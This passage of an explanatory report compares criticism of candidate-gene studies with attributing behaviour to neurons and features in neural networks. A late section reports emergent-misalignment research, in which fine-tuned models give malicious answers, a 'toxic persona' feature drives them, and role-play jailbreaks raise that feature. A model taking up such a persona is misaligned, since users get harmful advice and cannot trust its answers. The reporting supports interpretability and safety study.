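In the same data, genes did seem to matter in aggregate. Benjamin and colleagues measured how similar unrelated people were across all the variants, then checked whether genetically similar people also had similar attitudes. They estimated that common variants accounted for about 34% of the variation in attitudes to economic policy and 35% for foreign policy. The standard errors were large, about 15 percentage points, and the estimates for environmentalism and feminism were zero. For seven of the ten traits, longer chromosomes tended to account for more of the variation, as expected if the relevant variants were scattered across the genome. The team proposed a "law" that common variants have very small individual effects on behavioural traits.

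In *Most Reported Genetic Associations with General Intelligence Are Probably False Positives*, Chabris, Hebert and colleagues (2011) retested 12 genotypes that candidate-gene studies had linked to intelligence, using three samples of 5,571, 1,759 and 2,441 people. Not every genotype was available in every sample, so they ran 32 tests. If none of the links were real, about 1.6 tests would be significant by chance. If each genotype explained 0.1% of the variation in intelligence, between 11 and 15 would be. Only one was significant, and the association for that variant was in the opposite direction in the Swedish sample.

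Poor data did not cause the failure. In the largest sample, Chabris and colleagues confirmed two accepted associations, between the APOE gene and Alzheimer's disease and between the FTO gene and body mass index. In the Swedish sample, about 630,000 variants together accounted for 47% of the variation in intelligence, a genetic influence that the candidate genes did not explain.

Earlier replications had been misleading. Nine of 11 studies had reported an association between intelligence and one variant in a gene called BDNF, with an average sample of 382 people. A study of that size has about a 10% chance of detecting a variant that explains 0.1% of the variation. If the effect were real and that small, about one of the 11 studies should have found it. Nine positive results suggest either a much larger effect, which the three bigger samples rule out, or selective analysis and publication.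 Chabris and colleagues found no significant association with BDNF in any of their samples.

In 2019, researchers ran a much larger test of genes for links to depression. They identified 18 genes that at least ten studies had examined, including MAOA and the serotonin transporter gene, and tested 16 of the most studied variants in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They used eight measures of depression and also tested the variants in combination with environmental influences such as childhood trauma. Only one variant passed a lenient threshold, on one measure, where each copy changed the severity score by less than 2%, and none of the combinations passed.

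The best-known claim in this literature was that the short version of 5-HTT makes people more vulnerable to stress. In the large samples, childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by a factor of about 1.66, but the 5-HTT variant did not detectably change that effect (odds ratio 0.99, p = 0.91). Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large surveys measure depression too crudely to detect such effects. The researchers simulated data in which they set half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports by coin toss. Effects large enough for a typical candidate-gene study to find would still have shown up almost always.

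The 18 genes, as a group, were also no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. This matters for the defence against serendipity, because scientists had chosen these genes for their apparent relevance to depression and did no better than if they had picked genes at random. The study did not examine voting, so the result does not automatically apply there, but it greatly weakens the assumption that a gene's popularity in behavioural research is a sign of promise. It also makes the 5-HTT finding on churchgoing harder to believe, since the most famous finding of the same form, about the same variant, did not hold up.

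### Tiny effects or too many effects?

Candidate-gene research thus failed about as badly as Charney and English had predicted, but small samples are enough to explain the failure, and pleiotropy was not the main cause. Among 103 studies of how genes and environments interact, published between 2000 and 2009, the median sample was 345 people. In a sample of that size, a variant that explains 0.1% of the variation in a trait has about a 9% chance of producing a significant result, while a variant with no effect has a 5% chance. A significant result therefore less than doubles the odds that the link is real. Odds of one in 100, for example, would rise to less than one in 50.

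Selective publication made matters worse. In the same 103 studies, 96% of new findings were significant but only 27% of attempted replications were, and the replications that failed had larger samples than those that succeeded. None of these problems depends on how many other traits a gene affects.

Genome-wide studies eventually found associations in the same pleiotropic genome by using far more people. The strongest variant in one large study of depression had an odds ratio of 1.044, and detecting it with 80% probability at the ordinary 0.05 significance level would take about 34,100 people. In 2011, the first genome-wide study of intelligence with more than 3,000 people found no associated regions, according to the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. A later study of 269,867 people found 205, according to *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment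 bias*.

A genetic association can be trustworthy even when the same region is linked to many traits. *A global overview of pleiotropy and genetic architecture in complex traits* (Watanabe et al., 2019) compared large genome-wide studies of 558 traits and found that 90% of the regions linked to a trait overlapped with regions linked to others. Pleiotropy is therefore normal among well-supported associations as well as doubtful ones, and it cannot be used to tell them apart. Some of the overlap comes from neighbouring variants, so the 90% figure would be lower for individual variants.

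The list of effects attributed to one gene can include both real and doubtful ones, as it does for APOE. People with the gene's e4 version have a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease, which Chabris and colleagues confirmed. The gene is also reliably associated with slightly lower cognitive function in old age, where it accounts for about 1% of the variation, more than any other known common variant. But Chabris and colleagues found no association with the IQ scores of high-school students (p = 0.92), and the large depression study found no clear link with depression. It would be a mistake to reject the whole list because it is long, or to accept it because APOE is known to be pleiotropic, since neither fact distinguishes the two real effects from the two doubtful ones.

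APOE also shows why the kind of pleiotropy can be hard to determine. Alzheimer's may begin to impair thinking years before a diagnosis, so part of the gene's effect on cognition in old age may come from the disease. Alternatively, the gene may influence how well the brain repairs itself, as the review suggests, and so affect both ordinary ageing and Alzheimer's. Both explanations are consistent with the absence of an effect in teenagers.

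With larger samples, researchers can predict traits, but mostly by giving up on attributing them to single genes. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of many variants. Charney (2022), in *The “Golden Age” of Behavior Genetics*, cites a study of more than a million people whose score predicted 11.4% of the variation in years of schooling. He is critical of the field and compares the claims for these scores with those of the candidate-gene era. Even a sound prediction does not identify any one gene as responsible for how long people stay in school.

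### Important genes and specific genes

Once an association is secure, researchers still have to decide which genes to prioritize. *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies* (Spence et al., *Nature*, 2025) distinguishes two criteria. A gene's importance for a trait is how much it affects that trait. Its specificity is its importance for that trait relative to its importance for all traits. Pleiotropy lowers a gene's specificity but doesn't change its importance for the trait.

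One study compared ordinary genome-wide studies with burden tests across 209 traits in the UK Biobank, a large health database. A genome-wide study tests common variants one at a time. A burden test pools rare variants that disable the same gene and compares people who carry any of them with people who carry none. The two methods systematically favoured different genes, and neither simply ranked them by importance.

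For burden tests, the main reason is natural selection. A variant that disables a gene with large effects on many traits is more likely to harm its carriers, so it stays rare, and few people in a study have it. Suppose disabling gene A changes height by 1 unit and affects nothing else, while disabling gene B changes height and nine other traits by 2 units each. Spence and colleagues measure importance by squared effects, so B is four times as important for height as A. But B's squared effect on height is only 4 out of a total of 40 across all ten traits, so its specificity for height is 0.1, compared with 1 for A.

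If selection makes disabled copies rarer in proportion to this total, carriers of a disabled B will be one-fortieth as common as carriers of a disabled A. The expected strength of the signal depends on the squared effect times the frequency of carriers. B's squared effect is 4 times A's, so its signal is 4 × 1/40, or a tenth, of A's, and the burden test ranks A first even though it is the less important gene. Gene length also distorts the ranking, because a longer gene has more places where a disabling mutation can occur, and therefore more carriers.

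Ordinary genome-wide studies also favour specificity, but in the variant rather than the gene. Many common variants lie outside the protein-coding part of a gene and change only how active the gene is, sometimes in a single tissue. A gene that affects dozens of traits can therefore have a variant that affects mainly one, and a genome-wide study can detect that variant where a burden test would miss the gene. Chance changes in a variant's frequency over generations also make some variants easier to detect than others with the same effect.

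A high rank is thus a poor guide to how much a gene matters for a trait, and a gene with a large effect can rank low. Importance is the right standard for finding the genes that make the most difference to height, even if those genes affect many other traits. Changing height while leaving other traits alone requires specificity, which a variant that acts in one tissue may have even when the gene as a whole does not.

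## Why neurons and features in neural networks serve many behaviours

Doubts similar to those about linking a single gene to voting apply to neural networks, where many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such neurons in ResNet50, an image classifier. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, the other to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues found a neuron in the language model GPT-2 Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

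Recordings like these are only correlational evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls a neuron polysemantic only if it activates strongly for two distinct concepts and changing its activation alters the behaviour associated with each. A neuron that meets this standard is a closer counterpart to a pleiotropic gene than one identified from recordings alone.

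### Storing more features than neurons

Researchers identified polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, in image models in 2016 and 2017. These neurons became a central problem after Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 to explain networks as features connected by understandable algorithms, because a neuron with several meanings is hard to use as a unit in such an explanation. Polysemantic neurons are usually explained by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

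Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were present in most inputs, the network stored the two most important and discarded the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Sparsity, meaning that features are absent from most inputs, makes sharing worthwhile.

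For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network has to register three topics. It represents baseball as the direction (1, 0), tax law as (−0.5, 0.87) and cooking as (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first number is neuron 1's activation and the second is neuron 2's, and both can be negative in this example. To read a topic, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the topic's direction and adds the results. A text about baseball gives a readout of 1 for baseball and −0.5 for each of the other topics. The −0.5 is interference, a false signal that occurs because the directions aren't at right angles. Many networks use a function called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here it turns the readouts into 1, 0 and 0, the correct values for a text about baseball.

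Errors appear when topics occur together. A text about how the state taxes baseball clubs produces activations of (0.5, 0.87), so both topics have a readout of 0.5 instead of 1. If all three topics occur, the activations cancel to (0, 0), and later layers cannot distinguish the text from a text that mentions none of them.

If baseball, tax law and cooking each appear independently in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in only about 0.03%. A network that gave baseball and tax law a neuron each and ignored cooking would be wrong on the 1% of texts where cooking appears. Sharing neurons causes fewer errors as long as each topic appears in less than half of all texts. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the same cut-off for the squared error when two features share one dimension.

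Larger layers can represent many more features. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a layer of 8,192 neurons, the size in pythia-1b, typically overlap by about 0.011 (1/√8,192), compared with 0.5 in the example. Each feature then interferes only slightly with any other, but the interference adds up when many features are active at once.

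### What an experiment on a shared neuron would find

If a researcher removes one neuron from the two-neuron layer by setting its activation to zero, the readouts for texts about a single topic are as follows.

| Topic of the text | Activations (neuron 1, neuron 2) | Readout without neuron 1 | Readout without neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Tax law | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
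| Cooking | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Removing neuron 2 cuts the readouts for tax law and cooking by 75% each. A researcher who tests only tax law would conclude that the neuron serves only tax law. Adding baseball as a control would make this mistake more convincing, because the baseball readout does not change. Recordings could mislead in the same way, because the neuron's highest activations all come from texts about tax law. A researcher who looks only at those would miss its equally large negative activations for cooking.

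The 75% figure also understates the damage. Without neuron 2, texts about tax law and cooking both produce activations of (−0.5, 0), so later layers can no longer distinguish them.

Neuron 2 affects tax law, but it does not matter more for tax law than for anything else. Neuron 1 carries all of the baseball signal and a quarter of the signal for each of the other two topics, so a researcher could correctly say that it matters most for baseball. Two neurons in the same layer can therefore both be polysemantic while only one supports a specificity claim.

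Changing a feature can have side effects too. If the researcher steers the network by adding the baseball direction to its activations on a text about tax law, the tax-law readout falls from 1 to 0.5. In a layer of 8,192 neurons with random directions, steering at the same strength would typically shift an unrelated feature by only 0.011. Steering at 20 times the normal strength would increase that shift to about 0.22, which may be enough to change other behaviours.

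### Evidence from trained models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for superposition in the Pythia family of language models by searching for neurons that detect any of 21 compound phrases, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Three neurons in one layer responded more to "social security" than to either word in other combinations. Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other combinations, because the neurons had few other phrases in common. Attributing the phrase to any one of these neurons would leave out the other two neurons and the unrelated phrases to which that neuron also responds.

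One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven", among many other phrases. Across about 10 billion words and pieces of words, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". A label based on those 20 examples would have missed most of what the neuron responds to.

The number of features a neuron serves is easier to count in a small network. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained 50 neurons to apply the same simple function to 100 sparse features. In the solution they traced, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The result depended on how they scored errors during training. With ordinary squared error, the network computed half of the features and dropped the rest.

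A feature's importance also affects how much it shares dimensions with other features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) describes a mathematical model in which the network gives each of the most important features its own dimension and ignores the least important. Under some conditions, the features in between share dimensions. If large models behave similarly, attributions should be more reliable for features that matter a lot to the model's predictions than for rare or minor ones.

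It is still unclear how far superposition explains polysemantic neurons in large language models. Barez and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis, partly because methods that extract interpretable features can also succeed when there is no superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much superposition contributes in a trained model compared with the other possible causes.

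### Other reasons for serving many behaviours

One alternative is that the features do not line up with the neurons. Suppose two features have the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The features do not interfere with each other, but each neuron responds to both, so removing either neuron halves both readouts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemantic neurons to this kind of rotation. Non-linear functions such as the ReLU act on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. If rotation is the whole explanation, the sceptic's objection applies to neurons but not to features, because researchers who know the directions can remove one feature without affecting the other.

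A neuron can also come to serve several features by chance. Training starts from random weights, so some neurons happen to respond to two features at the outset. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that training can strengthen this overlap even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In that case, a neuron may combine particular features only because of its initial weights.

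A component may also do one general job that several behaviours need. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that activate on the punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons make most capitalised words more likely to come next and most lower-case words less likely. The lower-case words they boost most include "amazon" and "wordpress", which often follow a full stop in web addresses. One researcher might conclude that such a neuron starts sentences, and another that it writes web addresses. Both could be right about its effects, but "predicts what follows a full stop" might describe its function better. The first layer's block of neurons in pythia-1b may be an extreme case, since ablating it damages the model's behaviour in general.

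Finally, people may distinguish concepts that the network does not. A neuron that responds to "bank" as both a lender and a riverside looks polysemantic, but it may just be responding to the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tested this with 407 ambiguous words in nine models of up to 70 billion parameters. It compared neurons' activations for the same word in two senses with those for two different words that share a meaning. In every model, activations were more similar for the same word (an average similarity of 0.117 in LLaMA-2-70B) than for the same meaning (0.076 in that model).

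The problem also affects the features that sparse autoencoders learn. Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 36% of the features active on ambiguous words did not distinguish between their senses. One of Ait Hou and Hwa's examples, a feature in GPT-2, responded about equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "win", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. They describe such features as encoding word forms, but this one is active too often to identify a particular word and probably represents something much more general.

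Other neurons respond to categories that are close to familiar ones but don't match them. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that detects passive verbs and found one that also activates on nearby prepositions and some past participles. Another neuron responds to Canadian topics in general, though it had appeared to detect the names of hockey players. Barez and colleagues add that a network may use concepts that people have no words for.

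These causes make a count of overlapping neurons hard to interpret. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the most active 30% of GPT-2's neurons for positive and negative film reviews and found an overlap of more than 60%, well above the roughly 30% expected from two random selections. But both kinds of review discuss films in similar language, and neurons that respond to films or ordinary English would be active in both, so the overlap does not show that the same neurons represent praise and criticism.

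### Selective neurons that the network may not need

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that a neuron's selectivity, or tendency to respond to only one kind of input, is poor evidence that the network relies on it to handle that input. In a 2018 study, Morcos and colleagues ablated individual neurons in image classifiers and found that highly selective ones were no more important to performance than neurons with no clear preference. A separate team confirmed this for single neurons, but when they removed many neurons together, the selective ones appeared to matter slightly more.

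Redundancy could explain the difference. If two neurons carry the same information and either is enough for a behaviour, removing one changes nothing, but removing both breaks the behaviour. So when ablating a single neuron has no effect, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

Results from language models are mixed on how much selective neurons matter. A neuron selective for sentiment became well known in 2017, but removing it barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. A 2019 study, however, found that ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

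Ait Hou and Hwa's ablations in GPT-2 also show that selectivity can be informative, though less clearly than they suggest. For each of 53 ambiguous words, they removed neurons selective for one of its two senses and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Removing the neurons for one sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences that used that sense and by only 0.10 on the others. For the other sense, the changes were 0.55 and −0.10. Removing the same number of random neurons changed perplexity by −0.64 and −0.32, so only the 2.62 increase is clearly larger than the changes from a random choice.

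Leavitt and Morcos also trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond more to some classes of image than others. These networks performed about as well as networks trained without the penalty, and sometimes better. This shows that a network can learn the task without selective neurons, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has.

Shi and colleagues cite another reason for caution about labels based on recordings. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the texts that most strongly activated trained neurons with the texts that scored highest along random directions, and found coherent patterns about as often in both. A convincing set of examples can therefore come from a direction that has no particular function in the network.

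### Parallels with the voting genes

*Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, a note on Chris Olah's website, already compares neural networks to networks of genes that activate and inhibit one another, because researchers study recurring patterns of connections in both. The extension to pleiotropy and the 2012 critique is this report's own analogy, not a finding from either field.

| Objection to the voting genes | Counterpart in neural networks | What it puts in doubt |
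|---|---|---|
| One gene has links to many traits | One component affects many behaviours | That the component is specific to one behaviour, or exists to produce it |
| Many genes influence one trait | Many components contribute to one behaviour | That any one component is decisive |
| A variant may only lie near the one responsible | A feature may only occur together with the one responsible | That changing the component would change the behaviour |
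| Ancestry can create false associations | The choice of prompts can create false associations | What the component responds to or affects |
| Surveys measured only a few genes | Experiments test only a few behaviours | That the component is specific to one behaviour |

The first two objections apply together in networks, as they do in genetics. In the 50-neuron experiment, each of the 100 features used about six neurons, so each neuron served about 12 features on average. The effect of a single neuron can also shrink as a model grows, much as each gene's effect is small when thousands contribute. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated neurons that respond to French text, prediction error on French text rose by 8% in a model with about 12,000 neurons and by 0.2% in one with about 524,000. The neuron affected predictions on French text in both models, but it was far from decisive in the larger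 one.

Researchers who only record a network's activity may credit the wrong one of two correlated features, just as geneticists may credit the wrong one of two neighbouring variants. Sparse autoencoders can also merge two features into one. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that merging depends on how often both features are present, not on whether they are correlated. For example, two independent features that are each present in 90% of inputs occur together in 81%, although their correlation is zero. The parallel with genetics is imperfect because a neighbouring variant may have no effect on the trait, whereas a merged feature can include the true cause along with something else.

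The choice of prompts can mislead researchers, as ancestry can mislead geneticists. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a neuron that detects politicians. If the test set consists of the names of politicians and other people, a neuron that responds to politics in general will look like a politician neuron. If the test set contrasts politicians with random words, so will a neuron that responds to any person. In an actual test, one neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the random words in the test set to lower the score much. Unlike geneticists, researchers who study neural networks can rewrite the prompts and run the test again.

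The surveys recorded many traits but few genes, whereas neural network researchers can examine every neuron but may study only one behaviour. If they search all the neurons in pythia-1b for a correlation with that behaviour, they run the same risk of false positives as in a genome-wide scan, and they miss real effects on other behaviours.

A neuron can look more specific than it is when researchers test only a few behaviours. Suppose a neuron serves 12 of 100 behaviours, and researchers have correctly identified one of them. If they choose four of the other 99 at random as controls, there is a 62% chance that the neuron serves none of the four and so appears to serve only the behaviour they started with. With 20 controls, the chance falls to 7%.

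## The case for attribution in neural networks: direct tests, shared functions and better units

A neuron that contributes to a dozen behaviours may still be responsible for one of them, and researchers can test this more directly than geneticists can. They can remove a component and rerun the network on the same text. They can also look for a single function behind the component's many effects, as Fowler and Dawes did when they proposed sociability. If they find none, neurons may be the wrong units to study, and researchers can divide the network differently.

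### Running the same text with and without the component

People with different versions of the MAOA gene also differ in ancestry, upbringing and thousands of other genes, which makes the gene's own effect hard to isolate. In an ablation experiment, researchers run the same text through the same model twice and change only whether a component is removed, so any change in the output is an effect of the removal. A poor choice of prompts can make that effect look more general than it is, but the effect on those prompts is still real.

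Sample size is also less of a problem, because researchers can run a model on as many texts as their computing power allows. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, drew on more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads in a study of 34 models. Researchers can also measure very small effects. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and could detect changes in average prediction error down to about a millionth of a unit. Another team with the same model and texts can repeat such an experiment almost exactly.

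| Criticism of the voting study | Does it apply to a direct test on a network? |
|---|---|
| Ancestry could explain the association | No, because both runs use the same model and text |
| The sample was too small | Rarely for texts, but often for models, since many studies cover only one |
| People reported their own voting | No, although another model often grades the output |
| The survey measured only a few genes | Only if researchers test a shortlist of components instead of all of them |
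| Researchers could choose among many behaviours | Yes |

Ablating a component is more like knocking out a gene than comparing common genetic variants in people. This difference matters less for neural networks than it did for the voting study, because researchers usually want to know whether a model uses a component at all, not why one model differs from another.

The choice of behaviours is harder to avoid, because an ablation reveals only the effects that someone measures. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided choosing behaviours in advance. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied.

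Suppose removing a weight raises prediction error by 0.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it only in the rest of the text reduces the increase to 0.009, the rest of the text accounts for 10%. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, the rest of the text accounted for at most 25%, and the rule covered no more than half of the text.

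In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model, only 0.4% of the sampled weights reliably passed the test on new text. A weight that did not reliably pass may have several roles, but it may instead have one role that no short rule captures, or an effect too small to score. Even so, the result gives little support for assigning a single role to a single weight in an ordinary model.

Researchers can also misinterpret a correct result from a direct test. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Mrs Potter" appeared earlier in a text and the model has just read "Mrs" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Potter" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. Many researchers believed that these heads were the main reason language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt (few-shot learning). *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism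 for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that removing them lowered performance by up to 20%, generally much more than removing random heads.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the model could no longer infer the task. They then inserted a head's average output from intact prompts and measured how far this restored the right answer. In seven of 12 models, the top 2% of heads of each type did not overlap. Yet the top function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90% to 95% of all heads, and the reverse was also true.

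Removing the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some that represent the task. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt few-shot learning about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt it badly. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores does impair few-shot learning, as earlier work claimed, but that work was mistaken in concluding that induction was the reason.

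The answer also depends on what researchers measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) of a text than the 50th. On this measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Researchers call both measures "in-context learning", so two teams could have attributed what sounded like the same behaviour to different kinds of head.

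Results may not carry over between models either. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on the same text in the same order. One had all 36 layers from the start. Another began with four and gained more during training by copying layers from its middle, along with any induction heads they contained. Removing induction heads impaired few-shot learning more in the second model. Testing a head on a thousand texts can give a precise estimate of what it does in one model, but can't establish that the result holds in others.

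Finally, redundancy can hide the contribution of heads as well as neurons. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports tests of several models on repeated blocks of random text, where a model can predict the repeat only by using the earlier copy. Removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit from repetition. The loss was smallest in GPT-2-large, which has 720 heads, and such a small loss is evidence against calling the five heads indispensable.

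### One function behind many behaviours

Some components may have a function that unifies their effects, as sociability was meant to unify those of the serotonin genes. Olsson and colleagues examined three heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. One mostly copied repeated text. Another helped with translation by attending to the word in an earlier English, French or German sentence that corresponded to the next word. The third sorted phrases into categories. For example, in a list where every month followed by a fruit had the label 1, about 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the same kind.

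All three heads also met the definition of an induction head, which requires them to continue repeated sequences of random tokens. Everything they do could be described as finding something similar earlier in the text and predicting what followed it. If so, a list that included copying names, translating and sorting fruit would not be suspicious. The test on random tokens involves neither translation nor sorting, so it is independent evidence for the function that is supposed to explain both.

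However, Olsson and colleagues picked these heads as examples, and said their causal evidence covered only small models. The description also fits some heads better than others. On a scale of how strongly each head promotes the token it attends to, the copying head scored 0.89 and the translation head only 0.20. A vague enough function will fit almost any list of effects, so a proposed function needs to predict which behaviours a component will not affect.

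Some heads that seem to share a function are more specialised than their shared label suggests. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) ranks the heads of SpiritLM, a model that handles speech and text, by how well they match repeated patterns in each medium. Of the top 50 heads for speech, 25 were also in the top 50 for text. "Matches patterns" describes those 25 well, but the other 25 need a narrower description.

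A more ambitious attempt to find a shared cause concerns emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by training it further on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues proposed that the training strengthens the model's representation of a malicious character, and that this character produces all the kinds of bad answer.

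They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad code or bad advice, and selected the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most. They steered the original model with each of these, then tuned the steering strength for the 40 that produced the most misalignment, so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten features. Adding any of them to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting them from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

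The most effective was a feature they called the "toxic persona". In the text used to interpret it, it activated most on quotations from morally questionable characters. The strongest results of this search say little by themselves about a common cause, since Wang and colleagues chose the features for their effect on the same 44 questions. But several other tests did not rely on those answers:

- **Jailbreaks.** These are prompts designed to get a model past its restrictions, and some do so by asking it to play an unscrupulous character. The feature was more active on a random prompt of that kind than on a random harmless prompt 96% of the time. Against other kinds of jailbreak, the figure was 93%.
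- **Training data alone.** Wang and colleagues repeated the first ranking using examples of bad code and advice instead of the 44 questions. The toxic persona came 58th out of 2.1 million features. Three features for sarcasm were also in the top 100, although two of the original ten were not even in the top 1,000.
- **Early warning.** The feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad. Misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.
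- **The link to training.** Steering the original model with the feature made it better at predicting every set of bad advice, and worse at predicting almost every set of good advice. This helps explain why training on bad advice would strengthen the feature.

The last result provides evidence that the sociability theory lacked, because Wang and colleagues measured their proposed intermediate cause directly and tested the steps before and after it.

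The bad behaviours seem to have several intermediate causes, each responsible for some of them, rather than a single malicious character. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a feature for satire produced factual errors. The fine-tuned models also had mixtures of bad behaviours that matched no single feature.

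Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four openly available models. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of their answers misaligned. Steering with about a fifth of the features the team selected could also cause misalignment, while steering with randomly chosen features almost never did. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature for harmful jailbreak characters made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

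As with other steering results, the 62% figure does not measure how much of the ordinary misalignment comes from that feature. The reverse test, subtracting features, gave less consistent results. Subtracting one feature in Gemma 2 reduced misalignment to nearly 1% in all three subject areas, but subtracting the features that had been best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not work across all three. The increase in a feature's activation after fine-tuning also did not predict how strongly the feature would steer the model, so it is a poor basis for an attribution.

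If a shared cause produces emergent misalignment, blocking that cause during training should prevent the misalignment. Nadaf (2026) tested this on a model with 14 billion parameters in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the differences already pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

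But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on. The character may produce the narrow behaviour too, as Wang and colleagues' theory would allow. Or the removal may have prevented the model from learning that behaviour in the first place, leaving nothing to spread to other subjects. An intervention that stopped the spread but left the narrow behaviour intact would be better evidence for a separate shared cause.

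Shared functions may also explain less alarming behaviour. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B as it answered normally, played one of four characters and wrote stories. One feature was active in 4.3% of normal answers, 45% to 100% of in-character answers, depending on the character, and every story. Amplifying it made the writing more literary, and suppressing it made the characters sound like an assistant attempting a performance. The feature was also active in up to 23% of normal answers to users who expressed stress. Some of these answers were oddly theatrical, and suppressing the feature made such answers more ordinary. Danilov and colleagues suggest that the feature helps switch the model into an immersed style of writing, which would explain all these effects.

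In a preliminary check for the same study, Danilov and colleagues found that ablating one feature "rarely changed the behavior we knew it was tied to", though they give no figures. This complicates attributing behaviour to single features. They suggest that several features carry the same information, and that the model can recover it from other positions in the text. They therefore relied on steering, which adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies.

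This is a reasonable explanation, but it makes the attributions harder to refute. If a failed ablation never counts against a feature, all the evidence must come from steering, and steering often produces some consistent effect whatever the direction. At the earliest layer studied, 36 of 50 random directions passed the same consistency test as the chosen features. But none of the random directions made the model behave more like an assistant, so the specific effects are still evidence of what a feature can produce.

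### Looking for units with one role

If no single function covers a neuron's effects, the neuron may combine unrelated functions that would be better described separately. Sparse autoencoders try to do this by finding directions instead of neurons, which should separate features that share neurons because of superposition. Wang and colleagues said that the method gave them useful hypotheses more quickly than simpler alternatives. It is less certain that each direction is a natural part of the network.

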